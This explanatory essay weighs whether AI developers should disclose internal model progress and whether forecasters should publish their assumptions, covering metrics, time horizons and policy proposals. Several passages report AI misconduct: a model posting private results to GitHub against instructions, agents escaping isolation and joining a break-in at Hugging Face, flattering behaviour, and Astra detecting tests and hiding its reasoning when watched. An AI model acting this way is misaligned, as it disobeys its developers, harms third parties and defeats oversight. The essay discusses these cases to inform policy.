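# Should AI developers disclose their internal progress, and should forecasters publish their assumptions?

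## What AI developers and forecasters know that outsiders do not

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train AI models, test them, and use them in their own research before anyone else can use them. Some of these models are never released to the public. The companies therefore know what the newest models can do, how quickly they are improving, and what has gone wrong in testing, while outsiders do not. A few research groups outside the companies try to predict when AI will reach particular levels of ability. Each prediction rests on many assumptions, and a reader who sees only the final date cannot tell which of them produced it. People in the field disagree about how much the companies should reveal and to whom, and about whether forecasters should publish the calculations behind their dates.

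### What internal progress consists of

An *internal model* is an AI model that a company has trained and uses or tests itself but has not released. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, especially for research, coding and training later models. A released model can be in internal deployment too. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) chose this broader definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Earlier papers counted only systems that a developer keeps for itself, which left out models that do sensitive work inside the company while customers also use them.

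The simplest internal information is a model's test scores. Developers run each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and see the results before outsiders do.

They also track pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm, changes the sign, and averages over all N tokens:

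loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, and it fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 over that span. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI took it on its own internal code.

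Companies also know how they divide their computing power and how much of their work AI already does. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in mid-2026 that it had raised the share of computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code.

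Two measures of how much AI speeds up research are easy to confuse. *Uplift* is how many times more productive people are with AI than they would be without it. *Acceleration* is the pace of AI progress now divided by its pace in an earlier reference period. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of four times from a model named Mythos Preview. If that figure is taken literally, a day's work with the model equals four days' work without it, but research as a whole would still not go four times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its former time, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

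In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from inside. The Indian Express reported that employees estimated their own uplift at around 12 times, while benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

Internal progress also includes incidents, which show how a model behaves in situations its developer did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one incident, according to Transformer, the model posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private.

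Finally, companies have expectations about their future work. Pachocki wrote that a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI has also said it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

### How far internal models run ahead

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. This guess covers only the announcement of a capability, not its release, which is a separate event and sometimes never happens.

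Anthropic's 2026 models show the difference. In July, the company finished training a model that outsiders know as Model 2, and it described the model in a risk report on 14 August. The public heard of it within weeks, sooner than Kokotajlo's range would suggest. But Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model. Staff were meanwhile using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic then finished training two more unreleased models, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, and METR described both on 5 November.

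The size of such a model's lead depends on how it is measured. Anthropic called Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time. Model 2 led by 1.5 points on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer TheZvi (2026) equated that lead with about a month of progress, but he thought this was an underestimate and pointed to a much larger jump on a test of whether the model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers.

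An OpenAI model made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics, but OpenAI did not disclose until July that the model had also done something wrong by posting its scores on GitHub, at least ten weeks earlier. A gap remained in November, when OpenAI's graph of pretraining loss included an internal model that scored better than GPT-6.2, as TheZvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

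### Why a model matters before its release

METR explained in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before they are released. Most products mainly endanger the buyer, so testing them before sale makes sense, but thieves can steal an AI model as soon as it exists, and employees can misuse it. A model that acts on its own can pursue goals its developers did not intend, including during training or internal use. Internal models also write code and run experiments for later models, so a fault in one can carry over into the next.

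In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of these agents ran on an unreleased internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

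### Who learns what, and through which channels

Information about internal progress can go to the public, to regulators, or to evaluators whom the company chooses. Regulators sometimes receive documents that the public never sees, such as the regular summaries of risks from internal use that the largest developers must file under California's SB 53. Chosen evaluators, of which METR is the most prominent, can see even more. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models and safeguards before public release.

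*Tiered disclosure* means giving full details to regulators or chosen evaluators and a summary to everyone else. Developers usually do this through *redaction*, which means having information removed from a report before it is published. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on risks from its models, it cut passages that it thought would help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets. METR read the full text and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate.

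What does reach the public comes through several channels:

- A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, compares the models' hacking ability with that of earlier ones, and in it Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as low. System cards come with releases, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.
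- A risk report is a periodic document on the evidence a developer has about the risks of its models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted.
- Evaluators write reports of their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. An *embedded evaluator* goes further and works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff.
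- Staff make statements, often on social media. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed in a post that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and had interviewed researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces it in full.
- Some information leaks. In March 2026 two security researchers found nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic files in an unsecured store, among them draft blog posts about the still unreleased Claude Mythos, as the website RoboRhythms recounts. *Fortune* broke the story, and Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed.

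### What a forecast of AI progress is

Forecasters outside the companies work from whatever has come through these channels. A forecast starts with a milestone, an event precise enough that people can later agree whether it has happened. Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from defining the milestone differently. Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines it as AI that can replace most workers, or at least most who work remotely. Two people could give dates years apart for AGI even if they disagree only about what the term means. Some forecasters prefer narrower milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its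 coding AIs.

The forecaster then assigns probabilities to possible dates. In a hypothetical forecast, the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040, with the remaining 25% covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The *median forecast* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, here the end of 2030. The median alone doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks an early arrival is. Another forecaster with the same median could put the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at 30%, three times as high. Pachocki's remark about 2027 is not a forecast in this sense because he attached no probability to it, and OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target.

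Many forecasters do part of this work with a quantitative model, meaning a set of equations rather than an AI model. Its inputs are estimates, such as how fast computing power will grow and how much AI speeds up research. Because these estimates are uncertain, forecasters give each one a range, run the calculation thousands of times with different values from those ranges, and count how often the milestone falls in each year. The resulting distribution is the model's output, but a forecaster's final view may differ. If the equations leave out a chip shortage or a new law, for example, the forecaster may judge the output too early and move the median from 2029 to 2031. The AI Futures Project has published one such model, the AI Futures Model.

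Forecasts depend more on how far automating AI research would speed up further progress than on most other inputs. In some economic models, automation compresses many years of progress into months, but METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) starts by noting that significant disagreement remains.

### Time horizon

Many forecasts also use the *time horizon*, a measure METR developed. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. For example, an AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour would succeed on about half of the tasks that take an expert one hour, such as finding and fixing a bug in a computer program. The AI itself may need only a few minutes.

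METR finds the horizon by timing human experts on a set of tasks, having the AI attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, so a time horizon means very little without its success rate. A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that METR uses, through those two points gives the model roughly a 70% chance of repairing the one-hour fault.

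METR's tasks are nearly all about software, and few of them are long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a set of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, and all but a couple of the main group of 97 take between one minute and five hours. The remaining seven, on AI research, take at least eight hours each. Estimates for the strongest models depend on those few long tasks, and the upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours. METR can measure an internal model in the same way, but only if the company gives it access. A forecaster who extends a line through the published time horizons may be starting from models that the companies themselves have already replaced.

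## The case for telling the public about internal progress

The fullest argument for public disclosure is Kokotajlo's essay against training AGI in secret, which the AI Futures Project published soon after *AI 2027*, its scenario of a race to build AI far beyond human ability. He thinks companies have a good chance of building AGI before 2030. If only the builders and a few officials knew about the system, he argues, they would probably miss dangerous faults in it. Even if it worked exactly as they intended, they would hold more power than any small group should.

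### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to hide an AGI for some months while they use it to automate their research. They would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and the government shutting the project down. Secrecy would also be easier than in the past, because the AGI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

A few dozen people inside the company would have the job of finding out whether the AI was trustworthy. The company's leaders and some people from the executive branch of the US government, a similarly small group, would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks even leaders with bad intentions would bring in the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it. A president who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.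 The White House would consult few outside experts, because any of them might leak.

This group would face questions that are only partly technical. It would have to decide whether the AI should always be honest or may lie for the greater good, and whose side the AI should take if the company and the government come into conflict. If engineers could rebuild the AI so that people could read its thoughts, the group would also have to decide whether they should, even if this were very expensive and made the system weaker.

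Kokotajlo expects the people running a secret project to get some questions about alignment wrong. Some alignment failures lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them, while others remain visible and can be fixed. A hurried project will probably produce both kinds, and once AIs are more capable than people and have access to everything, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic. He thinks a secret project will most likely produce a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

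His worry about power applies even if the developers are right to trust their AI. They could use it to take over the government, or do something smaller, such as asking it how to avoid a trial over risks they took earlier.

Kokotajlo doubts that secrecy would keep AGI from hostile states, which might otherwise justify it. He cites the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly for fear that Congress would cut off its money, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI through spying and hacking, so he thinks secrecy would mainly keep Americans from knowing about it. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up the race, but he has since changed his mind.

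### How the predictions have fared

Much of this argument is a forecast. No company has announced an AGI by Kokotajlo's definition, so his prediction that they would hide one does not yet apply. But AI already does a good deal of AI research, and leaders have been more open about it than his reasoning would suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for how heavily the company's researchers rely on coding agents. In November, wire stories such as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled to readers around the world.

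The companies have been slower to give details, as with the model that posted its scores on GitHub. Close observers still have to guess how good the internal models are. *My picture of the present in AI*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts the 80% time horizon at a little over an hour for the best public models and a little under two hours for the best internal ones. The internal figure is the writer's expectation, not a measurement.

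The estimate of "a few dozen people" also looks too low for 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, so capable agents were in wide use among the research staff. That figure does not show how many people could use the newest model or see the evidence on its safety, and sometimes very few people see that evidence. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the group's first exercise inside a developer. Only one METR employee took part, and for three weeks he avoided revealing in meetings with his own manager how it was going.

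Cotra's account also supports the claim that outsiders notice what insiders miss. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss the information that companies had supplied for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Many new considerations came up once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more of its peers. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have caught the flattering behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in an update to its model GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence because nobody can check it.

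Foreign rivals may learn about internal progress even when the public does not. Anthropic holds that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones partly through distillation attacks, in which a lab collects another company's model outputs in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. But this only works on models that rivals can query, so it does not show that they know about models which exist only inside a company. The unsecured files that revealed Claude Mythos in March 2026 are more relevant, because if two security researchers could find them, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. The Manhattan Project shows that a secret can be kept at home and still leak abroad, but one case cannot show how often that happens. Kokotajlo's prediction about the White House concerns a stage that AI has not reached.

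### What Kokotajlo asks for

Kokotajlo is more confident in the argument than in any particular remedy. He would begin with chief executives, who should state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Companies would then make commitments, or governments would make rules, that nobody could keep while hiding an AGI:

- Once its models pass agreed benchmark scores, a company posts its best internal results on every capability measure of interest, on a public leaderboard.
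- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model still in internal use, to look for flaws and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that its AI will not cause a catastrophe, keeps it current, and invites public comment.
- Employees may post their views of the safety case, critical ones included, without asking the company first.

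The company would not release the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so terrorists could not download it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that bad actors would still find out about some things sooner. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback, because China already knows most of what it would learn from scores and safety arguments, or cannot use it to go faster. He expects disclosure to bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to checking the safety case. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

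### Four proposals that opponents could both sign

Some of these demands go back to October 2024, when Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in Time. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The two men still disagreed about the bill, but they agreed on four measures, any of which a government could require or a company could adopt by itself.

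A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its safety plan. It would disclose that the capability exists but not how it was developed, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. The company would also publish the document that sets out how its models should behave, as Anthropic did with its constitution and OpenAI with its model spec. Users could then tell whether a model's behavior was a fault or intended, and people would know what principles the AIs around them were trained to follow. The company would publish its safety cases with trade secrets redacted. The law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks, using the wording in the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

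Ball and Kokotajlo could both sign because none of these measures settles whether to regulate AI. They were unsure whether AI over the next decade would matter about as much as word processing or surpass people at everything. A public that knows nothing about what companies are building could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should, so people who fear either outcome want the same information. The safety cases would not need a regulator's approval, which removed the most obvious objection.

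Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) for why his company supported transparency laws in 2025. He argues that nobody knew then what form the risks would take, and that disclosure would produce the evidence needed to write more precise laws later. By June 2026, he thought the risks had become clear and transparency was no longer enough.

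The 2024 proposals asked for much less than Kokotajlo's later essay. They gave outside researchers no access to internal models, and each company's own safety plan would set the threshold for a major capability. Anonymity would offer little protection with so few companies at the frontier. Even so, companies were slow to keep weaker promises they had already made. In 2025, as Transformer noted, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies were both doing the homework and grading it.

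### Risk reports or safety cases

Kokotajlo and Ball wanted companies to publish safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with that emphasis in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects writing safety cases to harm researchers' thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. Their employer would press them to make the company look good, and very likely would not stop if they failed to make the case. They would also have less reason to look for evidence of danger.

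Greenblatt wants companies to compile the evidence on both sides. The report would cover whether the company had followed its own safety commitments, what incidents had occurred, what employees privately expected, and where the evidence was too thin to rule out a risk. It could omit an overall verdict as long as readers could use it to form their own. He thinks this suits a field where experts disagree widely about the danger. Checking whether companies comply with their safety policies would not be enough, because the policies are weak and vague.

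Greenblatt also considers a serious objection: developers should have to prove their models safe, and a risk report seems to relieve them of that burden. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for damaging evidence. If a safety case is expected, sparse evidence means that nobody can show the model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause, but in a risk report the same evidence could seem like a reason to carry on. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he doubts that finding a safety case to be poorly done would ever move anyone to drastic action, and he expects that companies would write bad ones. As a compromise, he proposes including the safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can criticize it.

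If a regulator could halt a developer that lacked a convincing safety case, safety cases would constrain developers, and the objection to risk reports would be strong. Neither Greenblatt's plan nor the 2024 proposals would give a regulator that power. When publicity is the only sanction, a collection of evidence is more useful to critics than the company's own safety case.

Redwood Research also says AI companies should publish a policy limiting redactions to valuable trade secrets with little bearing on risk and to very dangerous information, and should mark any cut that hides something important. Named outsiders with no financial ties to the company should see the full text and comment publicly on the cuts. Ideally, such outsiders would write the report themselves, with an employee's access but no manager inside the company. Greenblatt could accept delaying the full scheme until AI made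 algorithmic progress at least 1.5 times as fast, or could do some entry-level technical jobs. If AI tools account for most of Anthropic's doubled pace, that point has passed. He wanted companies to start trial versions immediately, and Anthropic's periodic risk reports now follow much of this pattern.

### Publishing the research itself

These proposals all let companies keep their methods secret, but *total research transparency* would not. Everyone could see whatever an AI researcher at a company can see, such as training code, model designs and the results of experiments, and could run any experiment the researcher can run. The idea is central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down.

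In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues for telling the public about internal progress, drawing on her experience of the alternative, in which METR questioned companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to justify every question to the companies in advance by explaining its connection to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though open questions like that are how people discover problems nobody has thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

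Open research would also make rules easier to enforce. Many AI companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to write down something other than what it is doing. "Too much" is hard to define in a law, but if researchers at rival companies could watch the training, they could object as soon as someone broke the spirit of the rule. A company would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty to itself into an AI that a government relies on.

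Model weights would still be hidden from everyone, including the researchers who trained them, and customers' data would remain private. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo likewise said that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train models, but that conversations with ChatGPT are a separate matter.

*AI 2040* proposes two types of data centre to put this into practice. One type would only run approved models for customers, and only the models' verified output could leave it. The other would host all training and experiments, watched by American and Chinese monitors. Each of these research centres would keep two stores of information. The closed store would hold the weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some settings, and no human could look inside. The open store would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the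 AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it, and whatever left the building would go into a public archive.

To make the weights harder to steal, the design limits all outgoing information to about one megabyte a second, and users bid for a share of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes. A thief who captured the entire channel could still steal it, but sending it would take about 23 days, in full public view.

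Customers could use models some way behind the frontier with no record kept, but the data centres would log work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Safety researchers would have access to those logs.

The AI Futures Project compared this design with more closed ones, using rough guesses about how many new algorithmic ideas would leak to secret projects:

| Arrangement | What the public would see | Share of algorithmic ideas leaked |
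|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency: researchers work inside a security boundary but can go home | Redacted reports by auditors | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security: researchers and auditors stay on site | Almost nothing about the research | about 14% |

The group prefers the most open arrangement because it fears badly informed regulation more than secret projects. It also expects companies to lose interest in racing to develop techniques that they would have to share at once, although a company could still profit from using an idea first. The group admits that companies might avoid safety research likely to embarrass them, since they could not hide the results.

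Kokotajlo's earlier argument does not cover all of this. Rivals may learn little they can use from test scores and safety cases, but they would learn a great deal from training code. Publishing the code makes sense only if an agreement already prevents rivals from using it to race ahead, and Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Cotra calls the idea a very tall order, since companies would lose enormously valuable property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects to have to work with a more limited system of outside auditors.

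### Developers that publish their own forecasts

Developers have accepted part of the case. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he conceded that the company might "totally fail", but thought that with such large possible effects it was "in the public interest to be transparent about this". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman preferred giving a concrete date to arguing about the definition of AGI. Pachocki added that the dates might be quite wrong, but that the company was planning around them.

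In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published this definition in the same post as the announcement, and it took the measurements itself. It also reported that, over six months, people had stepped in to help the agents at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

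The post goes further than Altman had. OpenAI argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies, so reports on risks and incidents are not enough. It wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

OpenAI disclosed that in August it restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone designing a pause on particular models would want to know how much work shifts to others, and only a developer could have supplied these figures.

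Anthropic made an even bolder forecast in March 2025, when it wrote in a summary of its advice to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work by itself for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. But in the document it actually submitted, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The summary's "expected" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%.

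Greenblatt pointed out this inconsistency in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in November 2025. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, then tried to make it testable. He read the description of powerful AI as meaning AI that could automate all or virtually all AI research, and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would consider the forecast wrong if AI obviously couldn't do this by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

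He also assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and worked out what people should see before then. In that scenario, by June 2026 AI would be making research engineers almost three times as fast and would usually succeed at two-week engineering tasks. The speed-up would reach five times by September, and AI would have taken over research engineering altogether by December. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was a speed-up of 1.75 times and success on tasks that take nearly a day.

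Progress over the year has fallen somewhere between the faster and slower paths. By April, Greenblatt conceded in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had expected too little progress, especially on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. He raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Anthropic's employees estimated a 12-fold uplift in October, which is well beyond even the faster path, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. OpenAI's record through July of human help on tasks that take a few hours fits the slower path better.

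Amodei's dates for powerful AI have moved a little. In January 2026 he thought it could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with scale for another year or two, which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

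## The case for secrecy, and whether openness speeds up the race

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish said that details of exactly what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive. They could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

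Commercial sensitivity is mainly Anthropic's own concern, but if the roadmap argument is right, even people with no stake in the company should want it to keep quiet.

### Trade secrets and roadmaps

AI developers usually treat their pretraining figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival that knows the leader's pace can plan its spending and releases around it. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

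Microsoft soon reported a figure for its own base model, and Anthropic published its loss curves on 4 December. Nathan Calvin, whom TheZvi quotes, had argued that such numbers couldn't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them, but a company can publish something even when doing so harms its interests. Still, three developers released the same kind of figure within two weeks, so it is hard to argue that such results must stay secret.

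A company's refusal to disclose voluntarily is also weak evidence against requiring every developer to disclose. A developer that publishes alone helps its rivals and learns nothing in return. If all developers must publish, each one also learns about the others, although the leader still gives away more than it gets.

The roadmap argument is much stronger for methods than for results. If a company announces that its models are improving twice as fast as last year, rivals learn that this is possible. If it adds that most of the gain came from a particular way of generating training data, they also learn where to put their researchers. McCandlish was defending cuts to details about methods, and the headline finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled stayed in the public version. Results can still help a rival a little by showing that a line of research works and making it easier to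 raise money for it.

Some ideas would spread even if nobody published them. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, gave the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. But anyone with access to GPT-3 could try chain of thought by typing a few lines. A new pretraining method may take many expensive experiments to find, so keeping it secret probably delays competitors longer.

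### Helping attackers

Published details of safeguards can help people get around them. Suppose a developer uses a filter to block questions about engineered viruses. An attacker would learn little from a report that the filter stops 97% of attempts, but could reuse the wordings that got through if the developer published them.

Developers can usually publish a result without the details behind it. When Christiano's colleagues published their evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, they left out the transcripts and the details of the agents they had built. Christiano thought they should eventually share considerably more, because outsiders learn less about a model's strengths and weaknesses from a bare result. Outside researchers also can't look for flaws in a safeguard they know nothing about. Software companies have long handled this by fixing a flaw before publishing it, which works only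 if somebody can fix it.

Disclosure may also help a model evade oversight. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra, which could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. Later models learn from text on the public internet, so a detailed public account of how a company monitors its models could end up in their training data. This is a good reason to withhold details of how a monitor works, but it doesn't justify withholding the monitor's failure rate.

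### The price of candour

Developers also point out that frankness draws criticism. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, complains that warning the public about AI's risks has brought Anthropic accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The American Conservative responded to the essay with *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which accused him of proposing rules that would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

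These critics were attacking a proposal to limit development, however, not a test result that Anthropic had disclosed. A more relevant case came in August, when Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would get out of control from "very low" to "low". The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* listed the new rating among the warnings behind growing calls for caution. Anthropic could have avoided that pressure by keeping the rating to itself. But people who favour disclosure want bad news to produce pressure, so they would be unlikely to see this as an argument for secrecy.

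Lawsuits are a more concrete deterrent. In November Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and until 14 December it was in a quiet period, when a newly listed company limits what it says. Section 11 of the US Securities Act lets investors sue over misleading statements and omissions in the documents for a share sale. TheZvi explained that if Anthropic released its pretraining losses, investors could ask why those documents had left them out, and could challenge every choice behind the figures. He wasn't sure how serious the risk was, but thought everyone would probably have to wait until the quiet period ended. Anthropic published ten days before then, though the law may have made it more careful.

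### Rewards for not looking

A duty to report problems can give a company a reason not to look for them. Suppose one developer runs 100 tests of whether its model will lie to users, and the model fails four, while another developer runs no tests. If both must report every failure they know of, only the more careful developer has any to report.

The argument is sound in itself, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than an observed fall in testing. It also applies more to a badly written disclosure duty than to disclosure in general. A rule could require companies to report every test they ran and any important ones they did not, so the second developer would have to disclose that it ran none. A government could also require testing instead of leaving the decision to companies. In November Amodei proposed that public agencies or licensed third parties test models and have the power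 to block them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Neither remedy helps much if the tests don't work. Testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### Misread figures

Raw numbers can mislead people who don't know how fragile those numbers are. When METR published its time horizons in 2025, many readers thought they confirmed that AI would replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts replied that the study provided little evidence about this, except for some against the most aggressive forecasts.

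METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which suggested that progress was speeding up. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and the model had solved some of the hardest. METR's staff urged people not to rely on the estimate, and Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

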